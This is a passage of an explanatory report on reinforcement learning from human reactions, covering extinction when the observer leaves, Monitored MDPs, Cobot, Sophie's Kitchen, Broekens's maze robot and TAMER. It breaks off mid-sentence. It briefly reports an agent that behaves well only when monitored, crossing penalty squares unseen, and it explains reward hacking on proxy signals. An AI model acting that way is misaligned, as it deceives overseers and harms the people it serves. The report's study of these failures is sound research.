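# Learning a social reward function from an observer's reactions, and using it when the observer is gone

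## Reactions, rewards and the problem of the absent observer

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent (a robot or a program) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In most reinforcement learning, a programmer defines the reward in advance, such as a point for reaching the goal or a penalty for a crash. In the branch called learning from social reward, some or all of the reward comes from the reactions of a person who watches the agent and smiles, frowns, praises or winces. That person is the observer, though researchers also use the terms teacher, trainer, parent or caregiver. The reward from the observer's reactions is called social reward, to distinguish it from task reward, which the environment provides whether or not anybody is watching.

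People's reactions are an attractive source of reward because people react to machines without prompting and can often judge behaviour that nobody knows how to put into a formula. But the reward stops when the observer leaves, and how the agent behaves after that depends on some details of how reinforcement learning works.

The emotions discussed here are the observer's, but a separate line of research gives the agent itself something like emotions. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) survey that research in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*. They set aside the use of human emotion as a teaching signal as a distinct topic, on which they found little published work.

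### States, actions and values

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) simulates a plant-watering robot in a room of ten by ten squares with eight plants. The robot's state is its position, the plants' positions and how dry each plant is. It has six actions: four moves, watering and staying put. After each action it receives a numerical reward: +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for pouring water on the floor. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

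Walking towards a plant earns no reward in itself, so the robot needs a way to credit a step with the rewards it leads to. The action value, Q(s, a), is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Suppose that γ = 0.9, that there is one dry fern, and that the run ends once the robot has watered it. Watering the fern from the next square has a value of 1, the step onto that square has a value of 0.9, and the step before that has a value of 0.81. If there were a second fern five steps away, the first step towards it would have a value of about 0.59, so a robot that always picks the action with the highest value would go to the near fern first.

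The robot does not know these values at the start. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, estimates them from experience. After each action it shifts the old estimate a small way towards what has just happened:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and an initial estimate of 0, the first rewarded watering raises the estimate to 0.1, the second to 0.19 and the twenty-second to about 0.90.

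### Two models that are easy to confuse

Getting a reward from the owner's face requires a reaction decoder, which takes a reaction (a facial expression, a tone of voice, a brain signal or a typed reply) and outputs a reward value. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, built one for faces. They deliberately kept the task's states and actions out of its input so that the same decoder could be used on a different task. As a result, the decoder can't produce a reward when there is no face to observe.

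A social reward model instead takes the agent's state and action as input and predicts the reward that the observer would give, so the observer doesn't need to be present. If the robot is beside a dry fern and waters it, for example, the model would probably predict +1. Both models estimate the same number, which makes them easy to confuse, but a system can have either without the other. *Value Internalization* (2024), for instance, has a social reward model but no decoder, because its simulated caregiver gives the agent a number directly.

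The decoder also supplies training data for the social reward model. While the owner is at home, the robot records each state and action along with the reaction that followed. The decoder converts each reaction into a number, which becomes the label for that state and action. A learning program then adjusts the social reward model until its predictions come close to the labels. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an experiment on the first half of this process. The researchers collected facial expressions and keypress feedback from 498 people, trained a model to predict the keypresses from the faces, and then let an agent learn from the predicted feedback with no task reward.

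It is hard to tell which action a reaction is about, a problem called credit assignment. Cui and colleagues point out that a reaction often comes after a variable delay, and sometimes before the event, when the observer sees it coming. A mistake in credit assignment attaches a correct label to the wrong action.

The decoder also makes mistakes of its own. Random mistakes do limited harm. If the decoder gets the sign wrong in a fifth of cases, regardless of what the robot is doing, the average label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for a good action and −0.6 for a bad one, so the social reward model learns smaller values but still ranks the actions correctly. Mistakes tied to a particular situation are much worse. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. If the owner smiles ruefully every time the robot floods the windowsill, the decoder labels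 flooding +1 every time, and more data only reinforces the error in the social reward model.

Sources disagree about what to call feedback of this kind. Cui and colleagues roughly define explicit feedback as what a person gives on purpose to teach the agent, such as a button press, and implicit feedback as reactions that happen anyway, which the system then reads as feedback. The survey *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) sorts by channel instead and classes faces and gestures as implicit. The difference matters because, according to Cui and colleagues, researchers in several of the earlier face-reading experiments had told participants to teach with their expressions, which makes those expressions more like button presses than spontaneous reactions.

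In this literature, "implicit feedback" can also mean what a trainer implies by withholding explicit feedback. Silence may well carry information when the trainer is watching, but it carries none when nobody is there, and a simple learning program cannot tell the two cases apart.

### What zero reward does to a learned value

Suppose the owner goes away. The robot waters a dry fern, nobody smiles, and the program records a reward of 0. Keep to the simple case in which watering ends the run, so that no future value enters the update. The estimate stood at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each unrewarded watering then multiplies the estimate by 0.9, and after n of them

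Q = 0.9ⁿ

which is about 0.35 after 10 updates and 0.10 after 22. The robot loses the value as fast as it gained it. Penalties fade on the same schedule, so a robot that had learned from the owner's frowns not to drown the fern loses its reason for restraint too, if it ever tries overwatering while she is away.

The estimate falls this quickly because the learning rate is constant. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* explains that a constant rate gives recent experience more weight and lets the estimate track a changing world, but the estimate never settles on the long-run average. With a plain average, 10 unrewarded waterings after 100 rewarded ones would lower the estimate only from 1 to 0.91. Future value also slows the decline. If watering left the robot in the same state, free to water again, with γ = 0.9, each update would multiply the estimate by 0.99, and the fall to 0.35 would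 take about 105 updates.

As the estimated value of watering falls, a robot that always picks the highest-valued action keeps watering until another action has a higher estimate. An estimate of 0.10 is still enough if the only alternative is standing still, with an estimate of 0. If sitting on the charging dock has a steady value of 0.3, the robot abandons the fern after the twelfth unrewarded watering. This loss of a learned behaviour after its reward stops is called extinction. It occurred in the navigation tasks of *Value Internalization*, where a standard reinforcement learning agent unlearned its goal-directed behaviour once the social reward ended.

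The algorithm's arithmetic is correct, but it records an unknown reward as 0. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) builds a formal framework around the distinction between zero and unknown. It splits the agent's world into an environment, which always generates a reward, and a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees it. An unseen reward is written as ⊥, which is not a number. In the paper's example, a household robot spills water while its owner is out. She would have objected, so the spill is as bad as it would have been in her presence, and her silence is not evidence of whether she minds. According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), older frameworks cannot represent this case; in reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the person's reward is either always visible or never visible.

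The framework assumes that the monitor does not affect the reward itself. That seems right for wet floors and dry ferns, but less obviously so for social reward in general, since some behaviour is good or bad only because somebody is there. For example, vacuuming at noon annoys an owner who is on the telephone but suits one who is at work. A social reward model would need the owner's presence as an input, and it would have to learn the reward for behaviour in her absence from what she says when she gets back.

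### Three responses to absence

The simplest response to the observer's absence is to keep learning and count the missing reward as zero. The agent stays adaptable, which helps if the observer really has stopped caring about the task, but it loses what the observer taught it and may learn something worse. Parisi and colleagues tested this rule on a grid of nine squares where the goal gave a reward of 1, certain squares carried a penalty of 10, and the agent could see its rewards by accepting a penalty of 0.2 per step. The agent learned to ask for monitoring when it was about to reach the goal, and to cross the penalty squares unmonitored because it counted unseen penalties as zero. All 100 repetitions ended in the same policy. If the monitor were a person, such an agent would behave well only when that person was present.

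Freezing the policy prevents extinction because there are no more updates, so the robot goes on watering for as long as its battery lasts. But it also stops learning. It can't finish a lesson that the owner left half taught, and if someone moves the furniture, it can't find out which of its new routes are any good. The closest thing to freezing in the experiments of Parisi and colleagues is an agent that skips the update whenever the reward is missing, and it did poorly. On two grids it took the penalty for monitoring at every step. On a third, where a button switched the monitor on and off, it moved at random whenever the monitor was off, because the monitor's status was part of the state and the agent had never updated its values for states with the monitor off. A frozen policy that ignored the monitor's status would have avoided this problem, so the result counts more against skipping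 updates than against freezing.

The remaining option is to use a learned model to fill in the missing reward, so that the agent can keep updating its values when the observer is gone. Parisi and colleagues used the simplest possible model, a table of the average reward seen so far for each state and action. Their agent found the optimal policy on all three grids, though it needed up to twice as long as an agent that saw every reward. They also proved that the method converges to an optimal policy if the agent can reach every situation repeatedly, the reward for every state and action can be observed at least some of the time, and the observed rewards are the true ones. Most homes don't meet the second condition, because the rewards for some states and actions are never observed there. A decoder that reads rueful smiles as pleasure violates the third, because it gives the agent false rewards.

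Mohammedalamen and Bowling studied what happens when some rewards are never visible. They replaced the table with a neural network, which can extend what it has learned to new situations, and let their robot see its rewards only in the left half of the room. It watered the plants in the right half about as well as those in the left. Then they put cacti in the right half, where watering one carried a reward of −1 that the robot never saw. The robot watered the cacti about as readily as the plants, although the two looked different in its input. This behaviour is clearer evidence of the failure than the model's average squared error, which was some two billion times as large on the unseen rewards as on the seen ones. That ratio sounds worse than it is because the error on the seen rewards was almost nil. Predicting +1 where the truth is −1 gives a squared error of only 4.

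Caution helps somewhat. In a further experiment, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and chose a policy that scored well even under the most pessimistic model in each sample of ten. This policy watered the unfamiliar plant that had most attracted the ordinary agent about a fifth as often as that agent did, and watered the ordinary plants slightly more. A learned reward model therefore lets an agent keep both the behaviour and the ability to learn without the person, but she can no longer correct it when it mistakes a cactus for a fern, or tell it that she has changed her mind about the fern.

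### Reaction, preference and endorsement

The robot might predict the observer's reactions perfectly and still be predicting the wrong thing. Suppose it also brings its owner a snack at eleven in the evening. She groans when she sees a bowl of crisps, a reaction that a decoder might score at −1. Offered the crisps or an apple, she takes the crisps, which shows her preference between the two. On Sunday, when she works out what she wants the robot to do in the coming week, she decides on the apple. This last judgement is an endorsement, meaning her considered approval of a behaviour.

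An agent that learns from the owner's groan may stop bringing food altogether, including apples, while one that learns from her choice will bring crisps every night. Each signal is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the agent optimises in place of what the owner wants. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent increases the proxy while what she wants gets worse. She can send the bowl back only if she is at home.

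## 2001 to 2007: the first agents rewarded by people's reactions

In May 2000, researchers let members of the online community LambdaMOO start rewarding and punishing a program named Cobot. LambdaMOO was a virtual mansion made entirely of text, where visitors typed gestures as well as speech. One visitor could hug another by entering a command. Cobot spent most of its time in the mansion's Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) gave Cobot nine actions to choose from every few minutes. It could stay silent, raise sport or politics in one of four ways, remark on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or start one of two kinds of "roll call", a game in which someone announces something, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who agrees joins in.

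Users could type commands that explicitly rewarded or punished Cobot. The program also counted gestures such as hugs and spanks, at a lower weight. Many users had hugged and spanked Cobot before it had a learning program, so these gestures are closer to spontaneous reactions than the commands are. Isbell and colleagues set the value of each gesture themselves, so Cobot had no learned reaction decoder. They used a simple credit assignment rule that counted any feedback received before the next action towards the last one. Cobot also answered questions outside the learning program, so if a user hugged it for a good answer, the hug counted towards whatever it had last done on its own initiative.

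Over five months Cobot took 63,123 actions, of which 3,171 (about one in twenty) drew feedback. The feedback came from 254 users, and 218 of them gave it 20 times or fewer. For most users, Cobot learned a policy that differed little from random choice. The exceptions were a few people whom Isbell and colleagues call its "parents". One of them, User M, gave feedback 594 times, and the policy Cobot learned for this user chose roll calls 99% of the time. User S gave feedback only 69 times, but that was enough for Cobot to choose remarks about the mood of the room 38% of the time, compared with 11% under random choice.

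Meanwhile, Cobot's average reward fell. Some users got bored with things they had liked at first, and satisfied users stopped bothering to give feedback, so Isbell and colleagues don't think the decline meant that users were growing unhappier with Cobot. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time even though Cobot was learning to do what they wanted. A program that counts silence as zero reward would therefore compute a low average for a satisfied user. In *Cobot*, a shorter account of the same work, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues list changing tastes and inconsistent rewards among the problems they doubt have any simple answer.

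Cobot dealt with absence in an unusual way, keeping a separate set of learned values for each user and combining only those of the people in the room. When User M left, Cobot drifted back towards choosing evenly among its actions, and when User M returned it went back to roll calls. Cobot had kept User M's values without using them, so the change only looked like extinction. This makes sense in a chat room, where a roll call can't amuse somebody who isn't there to read it, but it would be useless for a plant-watering robot, whose owner wants the ferns watered while she is out.

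### What Sophie's teachers meant by a reward

Cobot's users could reward it for any reason, and its designers had to guess what those reasons were. In 2006, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, studied people's reasons directly, using a video game called Sophie's Kitchen. Sophie is a simulated robot that has to learn to bake a cake: put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, and Sophie learns by ordinary Q-learning.

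Eighteen people trained the agent. They could only communicate with it by sending a reward between −1 and +1, which they set by dragging the mouse up or down. If they clicked on an object first, the reward was supposed to be about that object. The instructions described all of these messages as feedback. The learning program ignored the choice of object and applied every reward to the whole state of the kitchen. All but one of the participants still taught the agent the task.

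Many of the people teaching Sophie did not use rewards only as feedback on her last action, as the program assumed. For eight people, fewer than half of the rewards attached to an object concerned the object that Sophie had last used. The clearest evidence comes from positive rewards given to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie faced it. Such a reward can't be praise for anything she has done, so Thomaz and colleagues read it as a hint to pick the object up. Fifteen of the eighteen people gave such hints. If Sophie had just put down the spoon, the program credited the reward to that action. Allowing for people's reaction time would not fix this, because the action that the teacher has in mind hasn't happened yet and may never happen.

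The rewards were also mostly positive (69.8% on average), and most participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they gave up on negative rewards because she didn't visibly respond to them. Either way, a mildly positive reward from these teachers doesn't mean that Sophie did the right thing.

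Participants gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of a session. The opposite happened with Cobot, and *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* reports that in previous research, too, people gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. Motive is probably part of the reason. The researchers paid Sophie's teachers between $5 and $10 depending on how well she baked alone, and participants told the interviewers that they gave more rewards once they realised the rewards were working. Cobot's users had no stake in the outcome. If the rate and kind of feedback depend on what the teacher currently believes about the learner, the same behaviour will be rewarded differently on different occasions, and a model given only the learner's state and action cannot account for the difference.

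### Reading a reward from nine stickers

Cobot's users typed their feedback and Sophie's teachers gave theirs with a mouse. In *Affect and Learning*, his doctoral thesis at Leiden, Broekens (2007) used the observer's facial expressions instead, and also tested a way to replace the observer afterwards. His framework, EARL (emotion, adaptation and reinforcement learning), has four parts: a program that recognises facial expressions, a learning agent, a place to plug in models of the agent's own emotions, and a robot head that displays those emotions with movable eyes, ears and lips. The experiment used only the first two. Displaying the robot's emotions might not have added much. In *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, a later experiment in which people taught a humanoid robot the meaning of three colours, such displays neither helped nor hurt.

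The observer sat in front of a webcam and wore nine blue stickers: one on the tip of the nose, two above each eyebrow, one at each corner of the mouth and one on each lip. Before the experiment, the program prompted the observer to look neutral, happy and afraid, and stored the stickers' positions relative to the nose for each expression. During the experiment, it compared the current positions with these three prototypes, giving some stickers more weight than others, and turned the distances into intensities, such as 0.3 for neutral, 0.6 for happy and 0.1 for afraid. Broekens calls the method crude but says it worked almost perfectly for these three expressions, as long as the observer's head stayed in about the same place. Because the prototypes came from one person's face, the program did not have to handle differences between people.

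The agent then took the strongest expression and looked up its value. Happy meant a reward, afraid meant a punishment of the same size, and neutral meant 0. A faint smile and a broad grin gave the same reward. Broekens set these values by hand; decoders trained to learn such values came later. Fear is an odd choice for disapproval, and in the Dutch summary of the thesis Broekens describes the negative expression as an angry look. Any expression that the observer could hold and the camera could distinguish from a smile would have worked as a punishment.

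### The maze and the learner

The robot existed only in simulation, in a maze of walls, paths and food. Reaching the food earned a reward of 10, and everything else earned 0. The social reward was added to this, so if a smile was set to be worth 2, a step along an empty path earned 2 when the observer smiled.

Broekens laid the maze out on a grid but let the robot stop anywhere in it. Each cell measured 20 by 20 units, and the robot moved 3 units at a time in any of 16 directions, so it took about seven steps to cross a cell. It sensed the maze at eight points around it, each 20 units away, starting straight ahead. At each point it received three numbers between 0 and 1 for how much path, wall and food was there, which makes 24 inputs. Its five actions were forward, left, right, left and forward, and right and forward.

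These inputs describe the robot's surroundings but not its position in the maze. Broekens chose a layout in which the robot has to turn left at one junction and right at another that looks much the same. A robot that learned to always turn right would walk in circles, and one that learned to always turn left would never reach the food. The robot also has no memory of its earlier turns, so to solve the maze it has to pick up on small differences between the two views.

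Broekens used small neural networks instead of a table of values because the robot could be in infinitely many positions. Each network had 24 inputs, 24 hidden units and one output. For each action, one network estimated the value of taking it and a second estimated the value of not taking it. The second network helped the robot tell the two junctions apart. Another network estimated the value of the situation as a whole, bringing the total to eleven. The robot added the two estimates for each action, then chose an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen.

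The food could be a long way off. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Broekens used, a reward of 10 is still worth about 3.7 a hundred steps earlier, whereas with 0.9 it would be worth 0.0003. But values can grow out of control when the discount factor is close to 1 and the robot can go round in circles. To prevent this, he trained each action's network towards the usual Q-learning target, the reward plus 0.99 times the value of the next situation, but kept the target between the reward and the next situation's value. Because a network receives almost identical inputs for neighbouring positions, he also retrained the networks at every step on their existing estimate for the next situation. Without this correction, changing the value of one position would also have changed the value of the next.

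The cap greatly limits the value of repeated smiles. An ordinary Q-learning agent that could collect a smile worth 2 on every step by staying in front of the observer would value doing so at 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200, twenty times as much as the food. Under the cap, staying there is worth only 2, less than the food. The cap also means that a smile can change the target less than a fearful look does. Suppose the next situation is worth 5 because the robot has already learned that it leads to food. With no reaction, the target is 4.95. A smile worth 2 raises it only to 5, while a fearful look lowers it to 2.95. Early in training, when the next situation is worth perhaps 0.5, the same smile raises the target from about 0.5 to 2. This arithmetic suggests that smiles helped most before the robot knew the way, while fearful looks still had a strong effect afterwards.

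### What happened when the smiling stopped

For comparison, Broekens first trained robots without an observer. He averaged the results over 200 runs of 200 trials each, and a trial ended when the robot found the food. Within a run, he gradually lowered the networks' learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 and made the robot increasingly likely to choose the action with the highest score, so that it explored at the beginning and mostly used what it had learned by the end.

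He then trained new robots with an observer in three different settings, with 15 runs behind each average.

| Setting | Trials with the observer | Social reward | After the observer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 20 to 30 | +0.5 or −0.5 | Food reward only |
| Strong | 20 to 25 | +2 or −2 | Food reward only |
| Strong, with a learned model | 29 to 45 | +2 or −2 | Food reward plus predicted social reward |

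Broekens writes that two hours of smiling at a computer screen leaves one exhausted, with burning eyes and painful facial muscles. He therefore restricted feedback to a single cell of the maze. When the robot entered this cell during a trial with an observer, the simulation slowed to one action per second. The rest of the time it ran without human help. Even so, the three settings together required an observer for about 500 trials.

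In all three settings, the robot needed fewer steps to find the food while the observer was reacting. With moderate rewards and with strong ones four times as large, it gradually lost this advantage once the reactions stopped, and its learning curve rejoined that of the robots that had never had an observer. Broekens's explanation is that the observer stopped before the value of the food had spread back along the whole path, and the networks then went back to learning values that did not depend on smiles.

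The robot lost its head start. It still found the food, because the food still earned a reward of 10, and the robots without an observer caught up by learning the same thing more slowly. The maze is therefore a mild case of extinction. A robot that waters a fern only because its owner smiles would have no other reward once the owner is gone.

Broekens saw two solutions. The observer could keep reacting until the robot had learned the whole path, or the robot could learn to predict the observer's reactions and use the predictions when the real ones stopped. He tried the second in the last of his three settings. During trials 29 to 45, the robot trained another network on the observer's reactions. After trial 45, the network's output replaced the observer's reward, so the total reward was the food reward plus the predicted social reward until the run ended at trial 200. This time the robot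 kept its learning advantage.

The extra network is a social reward model in nearly the sense this report uses, except that it predicts the reward from the robot's situation alone, without the action. Because the 24 inputs depend on which way the robot is facing, the network could still learn that facing one way along the corridor earns a smile and facing the other way earns a fearful look. It could not learn that the observer liked only one of two moves from the same situation, or distinguish the robot's first pass through the cell from its tenth. If the observer got tired of watching the robot circle and stopped smiling, the network would keep giving the reward, though the cap on values may have kept that reward below the value of the food.

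The observer had reacted in only one cell, which the network could recognise only by its view. It would therefore have made a similar prediction for any stretch of corridor that looked similar, whether or not a smile there would have made sense. Broekens's results suggest that this didn't do much harm in his maze, but he didn't move the food or change the walls after the observer had left. A prediction learned from old reactions would be most likely to mislead after such a change.

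### How much the experiment shows

Broekens concludes that unless the robot has already learned the task completely, it must learn a social reward function for the benefit of the observer's reactions to last. He compares this to childhood, when parents watch their children in phases and leave them to work things out in between. The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment supports it less firmly than his wording suggests.

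The third setting differs from the other two in more than the learned model. The observer reacted in 17 trials, compared with 11 for moderate rewards and 6 for strong ones, and did so later in training. Broekens says the first two robots forgot because the observer stopped before the value of the food had spread along the path. Seventeen trials may have been enough for it to spread, in which case the robot would have kept its advantage with or without a model. Forgetting was also slightly slower after the later stop, because the networks' learning rate had fallen from 0.1 to 0.085 by trial 30 and about 0.078 by trial 45. Settling whether the model was responsible would require testing a robot with an observer in trials 29 to 45 and no model afterwards, and Broekens doesn't report such a test. *Value Internalization* and the work of Parisi and colleagues on unseen rewards make it more plausible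 that the model was responsible, but their evidence comes from other agents.

The number of runs is a smaller worry. If individual runs vary equally in all settings, an average over 15 runs is about 3.7 times as uncertain as an average over 200. Broekens describes the robot with an observer as learning significantly faster, but he compares averaged and smoothed curves and reports no statistical test. The forgetting appeared in two separate settings, while the evidence for retention comes from a single set of 15 runs.

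The observer could also see the whole maze, knew the way to the food, and rewarded the robot for heading in the right direction at a spot the experimenter had picked. Restricting the rewards to that one cell made the task easier still, because the observer didn't have to judge the parts of the maze where the right move is less obvious. Broekens concedes that a pair of buttons could have replaced the face without making any difference to the robot, and that nobody would be surprised to see a robot learn faster with an extra reward halfway to its goal. So the speed-up is little evidence of what would happen with an observer who doesn't know the solution, or who gives hints ahead of time as Sophie's teachers did.

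Broekens argues for using faces because people smile at each other without having to think about it, while pressing a button every time a household robot did something nice would be awkward. He adds that a robot would be more useful if it could pick up on people's pleasure or displeasure even when they weren't trying to teach it anything. In his experiment, though, the observer posed one of three rehearsed expressions to train the robot, so the smile was explicit feedback. He also suggests treating the expression as one more input, so that the robot could learn what a smile predicts instead of having its value set to 2 in advance.

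## 2009 to 2018: modelling the trainer's feedback, and the dispute over what it means

Broekens's simulated robot added its predicted social reward to a reward for finding food. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, left out the task reward. Their framework is called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The observer, whom they call the trainer, presses one key to approve of what the agent has done and another to disapprove. The agent learns a model that predicts this feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. A trainer can teach anything the model can represent.

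### From key presses to a policy

One of Knox and Stone's two test tasks was Tetris, in which the player stacks falling pieces and clears a line by filling it. Placing a piece counts as one action. They told trainers to judge each placement while the next piece was falling, to press "p" for approval or "n" for disapproval, and to press several times for emphasis. The program uses the sum of the presses as the label for that placement.

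The social reward model, written Ĥ(s, a), predicts the label from the state and the action. In Tetris, its input is a list of numbers describing how a placement would change the board, and its prediction is a weighted sum of those numbers. If it predicts 0.5 and the trainer gives 2, the error is 1.5, and the program adjusts the weights in proportion to the error so that similar placements score higher next time. When a new piece appears, the agent predicts the label for every possible placement and chooses the placement with the highest prediction.

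This is supervised learning (fitting a model to labelled examples), and the agent doesn't need to add up future rewards. Knox and Stone argue that a trainer who judges a move already has its consequences in mind. To convert an ordinary reinforcement learning program, they therefore set the discount factor γ to 0. This removes the future-value term from the Q-learning update, so the program estimates only the feedback for each action. The agent also doesn't explore at random. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the predicted feedback for it eventually drops below that for another action, which the agent then tries. This works less well when the trainer hasn't thought of the best action.

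In the other task, Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out. The agent chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for a trainer to label each one. Knox and Stone therefore divided the feedback from each key press among the recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each one. They assumed a reaction takes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely.

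Suppose the press comes just as an action ends. That action began only 0.15 seconds before the press, so it gets no credit. The previous action took place between 0.30 and 0.15 seconds before the press, and 0.1 seconds of it falls inside the 0.4-second window, so it gets 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 of the credit. The two actions before that get 0.375 each. The program then adjusts the model's prediction for this weighted mixture.

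The window covers only past actions, so it can't handle hints about future actions like those Sophie's teachers gave. Knox and Stone therefore told their Mountain Car trainers not to reward anything that hadn't happened yet.

Agents trained by people learned quickly but did not reach the best final performance. Nine people trained Tetris agents after two practice runs, and by the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines per game on average. The best comparable program that learned without a trainer needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines per game. Programs that updated in large batches learned almost nothing in their first few hundred games but eventually did far better, with one clearing 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents, which took less total time over 20 attempts than either of two versions of a standard algorithm. However, the agents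 with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the better version.

### After the last key press

A TAMER agent skips the update when the trainer presses nothing, rather than recording a reward of 0, because, as Knox and Stone write, the trainer may not be paying attention or may have stopped training. This rule prevents extinction. Most of the Tetris trainers did stop by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent further, and from then on most agents played with a fixed policy. The average score jumped in the ninth game only because one agent cleared 809 lines, which adds about 90 to an average over nine trainers. Knox and Stone report that TAMER did not unlearn in Tetris as other programs had, but they base this mainly on training by one of themselves, since most participants stopped too early to test it.

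TAMER's policy stops changing once the trainer leaves. It uses its predictions to rank actions directly and, unlike Parisi and colleagues' agent, has no separate values to keep updating from them. It can still apply the model to boards it has never seen, which a table of memorised actions could not do. Knox and Stone later used a planning program to look several steps ahead with the learned reward. An agent of that kind could find a new route after the trainer had left, but it needs a model of how its environment works.

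An agent can also keep learning from task reward. Knox and Stone proposed relying on the trainer early on and on task reward for fine-tuning. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), they addressed the case where task reward arrives after the trainer's feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), see the appeal of an agent that can learn without an active trainer. But they point out that somebody usually has to program the task reward, and learning from a person was supposed to avoid that work.

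### Neural reward models

TAMER's weighted sum is too simple for raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the state is the last two screens, or 51,200 numbers. They first trained part of the network, without a person, to compress the screens to 100 numbers, so the trainer's feedback only had to teach the small remaining part. The program also stored all feedback and reused it, updating the model every 10 steps although trainers reacted only about once every 25 steps. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. All nine agents then played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. The original TAMER learned nothing useful in that time. Each trainer had played only two games, so the comparison with them is weak, but deep reinforcement learning programs had reached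 only 35 to 70 of a possible 270 points after days of training.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare examples of behaviour instead of scoring single actions as they happened. The learner queries people for these comparisons while it trains. According to Warnell and colleagues, the method also needs about ten million steps in a simulator, which makes it impractical for a robot learning live from one person. Comparisons do have an advantage when a trainer's standards rise, which bears on the dispute below. The trainer will probably judge both examples more harshly but may still prefer the same one, whereas the score for a single action would probably drop.

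### When praise fades

Suppose the plant-watering robot's owner is delighted the first time it waters the fern, and the decoder records +1. The second time she is pleased, and the decoder records +0.5. The third and fourth times she expects it and doesn't react, so the decoder records 0. The average over the four waterings is 0.375. Once, the robot leaves the watering can beside the fern instead, which helps a little, and the decoder records +0.5. A program that stores average reactions and picks the action with the highest one would now leave the can, although the owner would much rather have the fern watered.

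TAMER gets this example right because it ignores silence and averages only the other two reactions, which gives 0.75. But if the owner tapers off more gradually, with +1, +0.5, +0.25 and +0.1, no reaction is zero, the average is about 0.46, and leaving the can again gets the higher estimate. A low learning rate helps. At 0.01, the highest rate that Knox and Stone suggest, a model that starts at 0 and keeps a separate estimate for each action would put watering at about 0.018 and leaving the can at 0.005. At that stage the estimates are roughly proportional to the total praise so far, so even +0.1 raises them. Once an estimate is higher than the praise the owner still gives, more of that praise lowers it.

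Cobot's users gave less feedback over time, but MacGlashan and colleagues concede that trainers would do this whether they were tired or had come to expect good behaviour. They therefore designed an experiment in which the agent's action stayed the same and only its history differed.

People recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The experimenters told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this, and showed them an example. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. After every step the participant gave feedback by moving a slider between −50 and +50, on a scale whose punishments included a mild electric shock. The dog ignored the feedback, behaving as described for two rounds, and in the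 third round every dog took the detour. The experiment compared the feedback that participants in the three conditions gave for the first step of that third round.

| The dog's first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been bad praised the same step that the others punished. Fatigue can't explain a difference between praise and punishment, so this is good evidence that feedback depends on what the trainer has seen the agent do before. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback. However, the participants had been told explicitly how good their dog was, which may have made them think about improvement more than they otherwise would.

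### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a, as before, and V(s) is the value of doing what the agent usually does in that state. Suppose ignoring the fern has a value of 0, watering it carelessly 0.5, and watering it properly 1. Careless watering then has an advantage of about 0.5 for a robot that nearly always ignores the fern, but about −0.5 for one that nearly always waters it properly. For the second robot, proper watering has an advantage of about 0. This explains why praise fades as the agent improves, and why a trainer may praise a clumsy attempt early on but frown at it later.

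The dog study fits the broader claim better than it fits the advantage. A dog that had always taken the detour and took it again was doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage was 0, yet its trainers gave it −18.3 on average. If feedback followed the advantage, a dog that had slipped from good to alright should have received the harshest feedback, but it averaged −10.8. The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant. Perhaps people expected the first dog to have learned from two rounds of scolding. Or perhaps they compared it partly with its own past and partly with the behaviour they wanted, in which case neither the advantage nor a fixed score for each action describes their feedback exactly.

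MacGlashan and colleagues built their learning algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on the advantage. Ordinary actor-critic programs have two parts. The actor is a policy that gives each action a probability, and the critic computes after each step whether things went better or worse than expected. COACH puts the person in the critic's place:

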